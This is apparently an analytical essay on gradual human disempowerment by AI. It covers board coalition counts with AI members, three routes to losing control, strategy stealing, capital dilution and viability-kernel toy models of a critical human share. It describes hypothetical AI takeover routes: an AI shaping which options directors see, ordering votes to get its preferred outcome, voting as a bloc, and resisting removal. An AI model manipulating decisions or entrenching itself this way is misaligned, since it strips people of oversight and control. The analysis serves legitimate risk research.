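$$\binom{9}{5} = 126$$

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. With nine people on the board, there are 126 minimal coalitions, each made up of five humans.

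Now suppose the company gives some of the seats to AI systems. If people still hold $h$ seats, there are $\binom{h}{5}$ minimal coalitions made up entirely of people. That number falls from 126 to 56 when eight people are left on the board, to 21 with seven, to 6 with six and to 1 with five. The first AI member therefore removes more than half of the all-human coalitions, although the eight remaining people can still get anything they agree on. The fifth AI member removes only the one remaining coalition, but after that people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote.

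These counts show what people could do if they agreed, but board members often disagree. Suppose a board has five people and four AI systems, and the AI systems always vote together. The people's majority is safe only if they vote together too, because the AI systems need only one person's vote to win. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the AI systems would get what they wanted 31 times out of 32, or about 97% of the time. By comparison, one member of an ordinary nine-member board whose eight colleagues each voted at random would be on the winning side about 64% of the time.

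### Three routes to losing the board

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and each would affect the board differently. In the first, which they call human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. AI systems might prepare the board's business so well that the company cuts the board from nine people to three. A minimal coalition then needs two members instead of five. Everyone on the board is still human, so anyone tracking only the human share of seats would see no change.

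AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that decide. The board still has nine seats and its minimal coalitions still have five members, but more of those members are AI systems. This change is the easiest to detect by counting seats.

The remaining route is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. Suppose all nine directors are human and are choosing a warehouse site. An AI system goes through 400 possible sites and presents three. The directors vote five to four for one of them, but they had no say over the 397 sites they never saw. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes and practically invisible. "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore," he says, so people wouldn't know about them.

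The coalition metrics show this only if the analyst counts the AI system as a member. The system now has to include a site before five directors can vote to approve it. Every minimal coalition that can get a given site approved therefore contains the system and five directors, which gives the system a veto. An analyst who looked only at the nine seats would still report 126 all-human coalitions. But if any director can add a site that the system left out, the system is an adviser again.

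An AI system can even control the result without hiding anything. Suppose it presents Leeds, Derby and Hull, and the directors are split into three equal groups:

- three prefer Leeds, then Derby, then Hull
- three prefer Derby, then Hull, then Leeds
- three prefer Hull, then Leeds, then Derby.

Leeds beats Derby by six votes to three, Derby beats Hull by six to three, and Hull beats Leeds by six to three. The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in the eighteenth century. If the board compares two sites first and then sets the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which site is chosen. A system that wants Leeds starts with Derby against Hull, so that Derby wins and then loses to Leeds. A system that wants Hull starts with Leeds against Derby, so that Leeds wins and then loses to Hull. The system gets its choice even though the directors vote sincerely and have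 all the information. This works only when preferences form a circle, whereas leaving an option out works with almost any preferences.

### One coalition that decides everything

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members can settle anything if they agree, and nobody outside it can affect any result. Moon and Boudreaux present this state as something to monitor, so that people can judge how far they are from the point of irreversibility. In the interview, Boudreaux says that in this state "the AIs are in control" and would have to choose to give power back.

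The end state described in the report's summary is a single all-powerful coalition, which could consist entirely of people. For example, three founders might hold special shares that let them settle any question together and overrule the rest of the board, with no AI system involved. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, or a dictator if it has only one member. Stead and Hobbs give a reason to take the human version seriously. Heads of state have historically needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Loyal AI systems could do those people's jobs, which would let a leader carry out decisions without them and shrink the decisive coalition to one person.

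More surprisingly, a board of nine people that acts only by unanimous agreement also fits the description of the end state, even though every member has a veto and nobody is left out. Its only minimal coalition is the entire board, which can settle any question. An analyst needs to know the coalition's size to tell this board from the founders' oligarchy, and who is in the coalition to tell either one from rule by AI. The number of coalitions alone isn't enough to make these distinctions, so the composition metric is the most important of the three for the question of human control.

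People could also lose control well before the end state. On the nine-member board with a simple majority, five AI systems that agree can settle every question, including whether people ever get their seats back. How far the board is from the end state then depends on whether identical AI systems count as one decision-maker or several. If the five systems count separately, 125 of the 126 minimal coalitions include at least one person, and the board seems far from the end state. If they are copies of one model and always vote alike, it makes more sense to treat them as a single member with five votes. That member can decide everything by itself and the four people can't affect anything, so the board has already reached the end state. The choice matters in practice because companies often run many copies of the same model.

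### The voting rule decides where the line is

The same division of seats has different consequences if the board needs six votes to act. The table assumes that the people vote as one bloc and the AI systems as another.

| Seats held by people | Human share | Five votes needed | Six votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | people decide alone | people decide alone |
| 5 | 56% | people decide alone | people can block but not enact |
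| 4 | 44% | people are powerless | people can block but not enact |
| 3 | 33% | people are powerless | people are powerless |

The critical share of seats depends on the voting rule. If people hold four of nine seats (44%) and AIs hold the rest, the AIs can outvote them under a simple majority rule, but people can block any proposal that needs two-thirds of the votes. If proposals must pass unanimously, a single human member with 11% of the seats could block any of them, though people would need all nine seats to pass one without AI votes.

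Under the six-vote rule, people also need more seats to remove an AI member than to block a proposal, whereas a simple majority requires the same number for both. Four seats are enough to stop the AI systems from passing anything new, such as a proposal to take another human seat, but voting an AI member off the board takes six. With four or five seats, people could hold their position for decades but couldn't win back lost seats without votes from AI members.

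Boards often have one rule for ordinary business and another for changing their own membership. Suppose a nine-member board needs five votes for ordinary business and six to appoint or remove a member. If people hold five seats, they can run the company from day to day but can't remove any of the four AI systems. If they hold four, the AI systems can outvote them on ordinary business but can't remove them. If shareholders appoint the board, people could recover from losing either kind of vote, because human shareholders could replace all nine members at the next annual meeting. The threshold would then depend on the shareholders' voting rule and on how many shares people still controlled.

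The share of votes needed to control or block a decision varies between institutions. Three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the United States Constitution, so 13 of the 50 (26%) can block one. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block most resolutions alone. In a company with ordinary shares, whoever has more than half of the votes usually controls the company. Anyone who wanted to set a critical share for humanity would have to start with a different number for each of these bodies, and then find some way to account for markets and armies, which have no voting rule.

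## Why might a falling human share become impossible to win back?

Boards and parliaments have critical shares because people wrote them into the rules. A critical share of income or armed force could exist only if losing some control made it easier to lose more or harder to win it back.

A debt can become too large to pay off because a larger debt produces more interest. Suppose someone can pay £3,000 a year towards a debt at 10% interest. If they owe £20,000, the interest is £2,000 a year and the debt shrinks. If they owe £40,000, the interest is £4,000 and the debt grows even if they make every payment. The threshold is £30,000, where the interest equals the payment. Someone who spends a tenth of their savings every year also gets poorer, but they face no such threshold because they can stop at any time and keep what is left.

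Only some of the reasons people give for expecting a permanent loss of control would create a critical share. Those reasons resemble the growing debt, while others resemble the shrinking savings.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they add, autocratic governments that invested in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. If AI systems produced most of a country's income and guarded its borders, a government would lose little by rolling back civil liberties. People with fewer rights would find it harder to resist being replaced by AI in more roles, and the government would then need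 them even less.

The nearest existing case is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. They cite a 1987 book on the Arab world by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, but use the comparison as an illustration and don't test it.

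*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and use oil money to pay for public services. They support the argument better as examples of countries where people live comfortably but have little say in government. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a more optimistic comparison from the blog No Set Gauge, in which AI is at best like oil in a "much richer Norway". Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its people and relies on their work. These cases are compatible with the idea that oil money helps autocrats ignore their people but doesn't by itself bring down an established democracy. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much harm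 oil does, partly because many oil states were autocracies before they found oil.

Oil states also test only half of the theory, because their governments can do without taxes but still need human soldiers, police and officials. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial, and thinks people's ability to rebel or refuse to work matters more.

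Suppose a government has 30,000 police officers and needs 20,000 to contain a mass protest. It will fail if more than a third of its officers refuse to turn out. If it buys machines that do the work of 10,000 officers, it will fail only if more than two-thirds refuse. If the machines do the work of 20,000, it can contain the protest even if every officer refuses. People then still make up 60% of the force, so the critical human share in this example is 60%. A larger protest would change that figure.

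There is good evidence that refusal to obey orders matters when a government depends on people. In Romania in 1989, for example, the army changed sides and the dictator fell within days. The claim that machines could make such refusal harmless to a government is still conjecture, because no government has put down a national revolt without human help.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, replies to worries about disempowerment that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. That is true in the scenario, which doesn't abolish elections. But Kulveit and colleagues ask why a government that lost an election would still leave office, and the right to vote doesn't guarantee that it would.

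### Power that buys more power

Money can buy influence over law and culture, which can bring in more money. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that build AI already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and they will have more to spend on opposing it as they grow.

Tobacco shows both that this loop is real and that people can break it. Many governments eventually banned cigarette advertising and smoking in public places, although the companies were still rich and many of their customers were addicted. Lobbying delayed those laws by decades but did not prevent them, because the industry never controlled all the doctors, journalists and legislators. For AI to make the loop unbreakable, it would have to influence the people who might otherwise object. That could happen if doctors, journalists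 and legislators all relied on the same few AI systems for information, but nobody has shown that it would.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, they would give officials more power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power would guard against bad officials, but it would make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

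*Position* runs into this difficulty with its own proposal. It urges governments to pass the token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But if the tax raised enough money, the state would depend on AI for revenue, which is the situation the paper warns about.

Dependence on state money may not make people powerless. Many pensioners get most of their income from the state, and politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut it because pensioners vote. Remedies that make people depend on state money are therefore a concern only to the extent that governments might stop heeding votes.

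Automation could also suppress the complaints that normally force a government to correct its mistakes. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. The paper argues that poor people found this almost impossible, so the cabinet heard little about the harm until its scale forced a Royal Commission. It adds that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner, which is plausible but hard to check. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how such a failure might reinforce itself, as officials treat criticism as an attack and unite against it, citizens give up or resist in scattered ways, and each side trusts the other less. Robodebt is some evidence that automation can suppress complaints for a while, but not that the resulting loss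 of control is permanent, since Australia scrapped the scheme.

### Why people might not take power back

In the RAND interview, Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people who had lost their agency might never recover it. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And AI would be part of so many decision-making structures that removing it would be costly and complicated.

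Boudreaux is describing an end state in which AI systems already control everything, so it is almost true by definition that people would need the systems' consent to regain control. This explains why people would struggle to leave that state, but not why they would slide into it from a share of 60%. Needing consent also wouldn't be an obstacle if the systems reliably returned power when people asked for it.

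Lost skills would matter much earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, even before it can do them. The resulting shortage of trained people would make AI more necessary, which would discourage training further. This loop is plausible, but skills can grow back quickly from a small base. If ten experts each trained one new expert a year, and each new expert did the same, there would be 1,280 after seven years. Recovery would fail if the last experts died before training anyone, or if people couldn't wait seven years, for example because the water supply would fail sooner. Otherwise the loss of skills would only delay recovery, unless something closed off other ways back during the delay.

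Of the reasons a lost share might be hard to win back, the expense of removing AI systems has the best historical evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* discusses lock-in, where earlier choices become hard to reverse because people have spent money on them, built routines around them and need to coordinate with each other. Its example is railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, but the Great Western Railway didn't finish converting its broad-gauge track until 46 years later. The historical cases are better evidence that removal is slow and expensive than that it is impossible, though AI systems could be more deeply embedded than a railway gauge, and some might resist removal.

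### Collapse after a trigger

A society might also lose control permanently without reaching any particular share. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system abruptly wiping out humanity, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

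Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems worsen each other. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more.

Kasirzadeh mentions power grids as a system in which small failures can spread, and a simple grid shows how a trigger works. Suppose ten power lines share a city's demand equally, and each fails if it carries more than 100 megawatts. When the city needs 800 megawatts, each line carries 80, and if one breaks, the other nine can still meet demand by carrying about 89 each. When the city needs 920 megawatts, each line carries 92. The same break then raises the load on the other nine to about 102 each, and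 they all fail.

The critical demand in this example is 900 megawatts if one line breaks, but only 800 if two break together. Similarly, the accumulative hypothesis doesn't imply a fixed critical level. A badly weakened society could survive for decades if nothing much went wrong, while a stronger one could collapse after a larger shock. Under this hypothesis, society gradually loses its capacity to absorb shocks, which could happen even while people still held every public office. After a collapse, it's possible that neither people nor AI systems would be in control. Kasirzadeh also allows for local recoveries, so a temporary improvement wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

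Engineers and economists have studied cascades in power grids and automated financial markets, so evidence supports that part of the argument. The claims that the social harms of AI would combine in this way and that no society could rebuild afterwards are conjecture. Kasirzadeh leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to other work.

### The case that people could keep their share

The case against a critical share is that people could compete by doing whatever AI systems do. This is based on an argument from game theory about games in which an extra move never hurts. In such a game, the second player can't have a strategy that is sure to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

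Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to AI. Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with its own goals holds 1%. People could form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI system, and each group could copy its strategy. The hundred competitors would then differ only in their goals, so on average each would end up with 1% of the influence over the future, and people would keep 99%. The assumption is that people can always copy whatever strategy the AI system uses to gain influence. If that is true, people who held 20% of the resources would on average keep 20% of the influence.

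If people could copy AI systems' strategies, their losses wouldn't speed up below any particular share. But on average they wouldn't regain anything either, because AI systems could copy their strategies too. A drop from 99% to 20% would be permanent unless people got lucky or the AI systems made mistakes. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts with humanity holding 100% of the power and not wanting to give it up. Humanity can then lose power permanently only by making a mistake. On this view, making one mistake doesn't make the next one more likely.

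Christiano gives a further reason for optimism in *Machine intelligence and capital*. Once machines can make economically useful decisions, most value will lie in things like machines, land and ideas. People can own and control these in a way they can't own workers, so those who start with resources might keep what those resources produce.

Christiano doesn't think people can always copy an AI system's strategy, and he considers the difficulty of alignment the most important reason they might fail. The best strategy for an AI system with its own goals is to put a very capable mind, itself, in charge of its resources. People can copy this strategy only if they know how to build an equally capable mind that serves them.

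People are also easier to threaten, because they need air, food and a habitable planet. A critic of the assumption illustrates the problem with a game. Two equally strong sides can each launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everyone. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. If the AI side cares only about winning, it will attack, because 60% is better than 50%. The human side values winning at 3, survival under AI rule at 2 and destruction at 0. Attacking first gives people an expected value of 1.8 (60% of 3), waiting for the AI side to attack gives 1.2 (60% of 2), and surrendering gives 2. They therefore surrender, even though both sides have the same weapon. Copying the other side's strategy protects a side's share when one side's loss is always the other's gain, but in this game both can lose, and people want to avoid that more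 than the AI side does.

People also want to spend some of their wealth on their own lives, while an AI system might invest all of its wealth in future influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time disadvantage. Suppose people hold 90% of resources and AI systems hold 10%. If people set aside half of theirs for ordinary life, they have 45% left to compete with the AI systems' 10%, so their share of the remaining resources falls from 90% to about 82%. It falls further only if they later spend some of the other half too.

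People might also hand their resources to an AI system that seems trustworthy but isn't. Or an AI system might obey its owner too literally and repeat the owner's mistakes, while a rival without an owner avoids them. Christiano answers that a good assistant would act on what its owner would want after careful thought, including the wish to stay in control. That helps only if somebody knows how to build such an assistant, so the argument again depends on solving alignment.

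Copying also fails against a group that always votes together. On the nine-member board, the four people can copy everything the five AI members do and still lose every vote. The argument's symmetry holds only if AI members side with people as readily as with each other, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model.

### Would owning the capital be enough?

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people could begin the age of advanced AI owning everything and still lose most of their power peacefully. His example is the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics at a time when industry needed huge investments, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English aristocracy as an example.

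Millidge gives several reasons why landowners fell behind industrialists. Factories and railways were a new kind of capital that grew much faster than farmland. Landowners could have tried to invest in everything, but most growth went to new firms, which are hard for outsiders to buy into early. They also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of their land, because they didn't know how much a factory on it would earn. People who invest in an AI economy might likewise fail to capture everything it produces, and independent AI systems could keep and reinvest the rest.

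Even small losses add up. If 1% of wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they lost half their share each round, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds. But the rate of loss doesn't rise as their share falls. They lose the same proportion whether they start a round with 90% or 9%, and their share would stop falling if wealth stopped passing to newcomers. Dilution can therefore take away nearly all of people's capital without creating a critical share.

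The problem Millidge raises about managers comes closer to creating a point of no return. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than the people who run it, and AI managers could widen that gap by working faster and in fields that no investor understands. Owners who understand less are less likely to notice decisions they should object to, so they might hand over even more control. Millidge suggests that people could pass the practical point of no return while they still owned most of the economy.

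Some LessWrong readers of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this overlooks families ruined by revolutions and land reforms. The heirs' wealth is also consistent with Millidge's argument, because he expects people to grow richer while their share shrinks. Another reader made the stronger objection that the comparison with aristocrats fails if people can build AI systems that are both competitive and fully loyal. People would then be like aristocrats who had 80% of the capital and also had 80% of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

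*Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a force that works against dilution, citing the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. If large fortunes grow faster than small ones, humans have an advantage because they start with nearly all the capital. But if AI systems ever held the larger funds, the same force could work against humans, and it would then create a critical share. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that existing wealth will matter more, but warns that this could lock in a ruling caste with less reason to care about everyone else.

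The aristocracy's decline is good evidence that a class can own most of the capital and still lose its dominance. But it is one case, and the aristocrats lost to other people, not to AI. It also doesn't show any share of land or wealth below which the decline became irreversible.

### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, mainly because the feedback they describe works in only one direction. In their accounts, each loss leads to further losses while the public mostly looks on.

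Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on AI use. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it. He also suggests that the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

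This objection most weakens the step from losing work to losing political influence. People who lose their jobs still have votes, and for a time they can strike, so a fall in labour's share of income could make them more politically active. Jedlička also weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so one of them might keep skills and institutions that another loses. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least power, which would put pressure on the others to follow.

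The critique weakens the argument about soldiers and police much less. Jedlička grants that the early machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and the British government used troops against the Luddites. Resistance might work well while a government still needs people to enforce its orders and fail once it doesn't. The argument about lock-in also survives, since Jedlička counts lock-in among the mechanisms that shape the future of AI. The critique applies only partly to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. She neglects organised opposition, but a violent conflict over AI could itself be the trigger she describes.

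The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks "checks and balances forever" is the more likely outcome, because AI systems in China and America are unlikely to band together against people. Mowshowitz replies that gradual disempowerment doesn't require such an alliance, because competition alone could lead firms and governments to put AI in charge. That competition would protect people only if some competitors still needed people to win.

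Jedlička leaves open the possibility of a permanent loss. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a government which crushed a revolt might emerge stronger and permanently set its society's course.

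## How do the two framings relate in a simple model?

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin and others have developed since the 1970s, deals with systems that must stay within limits, such as a fish stock that mustn't collapse or a climate that mustn't get too hot. It can treat a deadline and a critical level as two ways to describe the same boundary, so it is useful for comparing a point of no return with a control-share threshold.

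### States that haven't failed yet but will

A viability problem has a state (the numbers that describe the situation), controls (what people can do about it), a rule for how the state changes, and a set of acceptable states. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lake next to farms. The state consists of the concentration of phosphorus in the lake and the amount that flows in, much of it from fertiliser. The control is how quickly farmers and local authorities change the inflow. A state is acceptable if the concentration is at most 1.4 micrograms per litre, because more would ruin the lake, and the inflow is at least 0.1 in the same units, because less would ruin the farmers.

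In one of the states in this example, the water is still clean and the farms are still in business, but so much phosphorus is flowing in that the concentration will pass the limit before any cuts take effect, even if the farmers reduce the inflow as fast as they are willing to.

The viability kernel leaves out states like this. It is the set of states from which some available course of action avoids failure for ever. If $K$ is the set of acceptable states, $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $u(t)$ is what people do at that time, then

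$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some choice of } u \text{ keeps } x(t) \text{ in } K \text{ for all } t \geq 0\}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, study hake and anchovy off Peru, where a state is acceptable if there are enough of both fish in the sea and enough of both in the nets. They point out that the kernel is generally smaller than the acceptable set. They also describe a way to find it by elimination. Start with all the acceptable states and remove those from which every option leads to failure in the next period. Then remove those from which every option leads to a state that has already gone, and repeat. If a round removes nothing, whatever is left is the kernel.

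Engineers have the same problem with robots. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) notes that telling a controller to avoid failure at each step isn't enough, because the robot may leave the kernel before it fails. After that, it will fail within a finite time whatever the controller does.

A point of no return is therefore the moment when a path leaves the kernel. The controls represent who can act and how, and the acceptable set excludes the outcome they want to avoid. But the mathematics doesn't determine what counts as acceptable. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* makes this point about fish, where the limits depend on both biology and how much people value jobs and food. A minimum acceptable level of human control would also depend partly on what people value.

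### Weaker controls bring the moment forward

Removing some of people's options shrinks the kernel or leaves it unchanged, because any plan that works with fewer options also works with more. A path heading for the kernel's edge therefore reaches it at the same time or sooner.

Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, model a fishery where fishing effort can't drop to zero overnight, because it takes time to take boats out of service. They count a state as acceptable if the fishery covers its costs. Well inside the kernel, the government has several policies to choose from. At the part of the edge where fish are scarce and there are too many boats, its only option is to cut fishing as fast as the fleet can bear. This is the "last" moment at which it can still prevent losses, though the fishery may still be making money. Depending mainly on how fast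 the fish reproduce, all, part or none of the acceptable set could lie in the kernel.

Climate models show the same effect. *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, 2017) looked for every policy that would keep carbon dioxide in the air below 550 parts per million until 2100. It varied how quickly governments could scale up their emissions cuts. If the size of the cut could double every five years, governments could start small, but if it could grow by only a fifth, they would need to cut emissions by about 33% immediately. In this model, every path crosses the limit if effective policies start after 2035. For the stricter target of returning to 350 parts per million by 2100, no policy worked from 2010 onwards, even when cuts could grow three times as fast. Some worked once the model included a new control, technology that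 removes carbon dioxide from the air.

### Failing and then recovering

Leaving the kernel makes failure certain, but not necessarily permanent. Béné and colleagues distinguish between overfishing that leads to a period of losses, after which the stock recovers, and overfishing that wipes out the fish and closes the fishery for good. Martinet, Thebaud and Doyen (2007), in *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries*, study such recoveries in the Bay of Biscay's langoustine fishery and describe each path by how many periods it spends outside the limits.

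The tool for this is the capture basin, the set of states from which people can reach a given target in a finite time. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) use both ideas to sort states by how safe they are. They picture ducklings on a river with a nest, some calm water, some waterfalls and a stretch full of predators. The ducklings are safe in the nest without doing anything, but in some of the calm water they have to keep swimming to stay safe. Below a waterfall, they may or may not be able to swim to somewhere good. The worst states, which the paper calls trenches, are those from which nobody can ever reach an acceptable state again.

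Two moments could therefore count as a point of no return. Preventing any loss of control, however brief, becomes impossible once a path leaves the viability kernel. Preventing permanent loss becomes impossible only once the path leaves the kernel's capture basin, the set of states from which people could still get back to lasting safety. For example, an occupied country that can still win back its freedom has passed the first point but not the second.

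### A toy model of the human share

The following model puts a control share and a point of no return into the same equation. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast.

Let $h$ be the share of control that people hold, from 0 to 1. Let $s$ be the competitive advantage of AI, which pulls the share down, and $k$ the strength of human countermeasures, such as regulation or strikes. Let $c$ be how well people coordinate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The share changes at the rate

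$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1-h)(kch - s)$$

The factor $h(1-h)$ keeps the share between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly near either end. The bracket determines the direction. If $kch$ is larger than $s$, people gain control, and if it is smaller, they lose it. The two are equal when

$$h^* = \frac{s}{kc}$$

which is the critical share. Above $h^*$ the human share grows and below it the share falls, for as long as $s$, $k$ and $c$ stay the same.

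The model has a critical share only because it multiplies $kc$ by $h$, which assumes that people's countermeasures weaken as they lose control. Without this feedback, the bracket would be $kc - s$, and no particular share would matter. The evidence for this kind of feedback is mixed.

Suppose $s$ is 0.1 per year and $k$ is 0.5 per year. With perfect coordination ($c = 1$), the critical share is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. With half as much coordination ($c = 0.5$), it is 0.4. At $c = 0.2$ the critical share is 1, so if people have anything less than total control, their share shrinks.

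Coordination is the control in this model, since it is what people can change. Suppose they count any share of at least 0.1 as acceptable. If they can coordinate perfectly, the viability kernel is every share of at least 0.2. Shares between 0.1 and 0.2 are like the lake that is still clean but already has too much phosphorus flowing in. Once their share falls below 0.2, people can't get back to 0.2 even with perfect coordination, so they lose control for good as soon as they leave the kernel. The model therefore has no temporary losses like those in fisheries.

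If people in the model start with half of all control and don't coordinate at all, their share falls to 0.4 after about 4 years, 0.2 after about 14 and 0.1 after about 22. The point of no return depends on how well they could coordinate if they tried.

| Best coordination people could manage | Critical share | Point of no return, starting from a share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | after about 14 years |
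| 0.5 | 0.4 | after about 4 years |
| 0.2 | 1 | already past |

All three societies follow the same path as long as nobody acts. They differ only in what people could do to change it, and this difference shifts the date of the point of no return by ten years between the first two rows.

Acting too late to prevent failure still delays it. If people start to coordinate perfectly when their share has just fallen to 0.19, the share takes about another 35 years to fall to 0.1. From 0.15, it takes between 12 and 13 years. Anyone who checked only whether things would still be acceptable in ten years would therefore call a share of 0.15 safe. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) calls the set of states that can last for a given time $T$ the $T$-viability kernel. It always contains the true kernel, and it can also contain many states that will fail later.

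The closest published model to this one, in *Viability and Resilience of Languages in Competition*, describes two languages competing for the same speakers. If each language's prestige is fixed, they can't coexist stably. But if a government can change their prestige, for example by teaching the weaker language in schools, it can keep both above a minimum share of speakers. So whether a language survives depends on both its current share and what its supporters can do.

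### Passing the critical share without losing any

The toy model's critical share is fixed only if $s$, $k$ and $c$ are fixed. Suppose people hold half of all control and are content with that. At $s = 0.1$ they can keep their share at 0.5 with a coordination level of 0.4, so they coordinate no more than that. They seem to have a large safety margin, because with perfect coordination they could recover from any share down to 0.2.

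Then a new generation of AI systems triples the competitive advantage of AI, from 0.1 to 0.3, in a few weeks. The critical share at perfect coordination rises from 0.2 to 0.6. People still hold a share of 0.5, because control hasn't had time to shift, but that is now below the critical share. Even if they start to coordinate perfectly the next day, their share will fall below 0.1 in about 16 years.

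The human share didn't change on the day humans passed the point of no return, so someone tracking only that share would have missed it. Someone also tracking the critical share would have noticed, but only by monitoring $s$, which is not itself a share.

The same thing can happen if people get worse at responding. If political divisions cut the best coordination people could manage from 1 to 0.3, the critical share at $s = 0.1$ would rise to about 0.67, again without anyone losing a job or a vote.

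### A change that people can see coming

The formula $s/(kc)$ can also give the wrong answer before anything has changed. Suppose everyone knows that $s$ will stay at 0.1 for ten years and then jump to 0.3, perhaps because a much better type of AI chip is due to go on sale. The formula gives a critical share of 0.2 today. But people will need a share of at least 0.6 once the jump happens, so they have ten years to reach it.

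Even with perfect coordination from the start, a society will reach a share of 0.6 before $s$ jumps in year ten only if it holds at least about 0.32 today. A society that starts at 0.25 will fail, although it is well above 0.2, because it would need almost 19 years to reach 0.6. Its share rises every year to about 0.34 by year ten. After $s$ jumps, the share falls below 0.25 before the end of year thirteen and below 0.1 by about year eighteen. This society had already passed its point of no return at the start, even though its share of control grew for the next ten years.

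Aubin's lecture notes include a standard method for problems like this, which treats time as part of the state. Time becomes an extra variable that goes up by one each year, whatever people do. The kernel is then a region on a chart with time along one axis and the human share along the other. Its lower edge is the critical share, which in this example rises from about 0.32 today to about 0.42 in five years and 0.6 in ten.

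A society can cross that curve even if its share of control stays the same. Suppose people hold a share of 0.4 and keep it there with a coordination level of 0.5. Because 0.4 is twice today's critical share, they see no reason to try harder. Even with perfect coordination, they would need about five and a half years to get from 0.4 to 0.6, so they must start within about four and a half years. If they don't, they pass the point of no return during the fifth year, more than five years before AI gets any stronger.

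### When a fixed share is enough

A fixed share marks the point of no return only when one number describes the whole situation and nothing else changes. In the toy model, this means that $h$ measures all the control there is, and that $s$, $k$ and the best coordination people can manage stay constant. The path then leaves the kernel exactly when the share drops below $s/(kc)$, so knowing the share is enough to tell whether it is too late.

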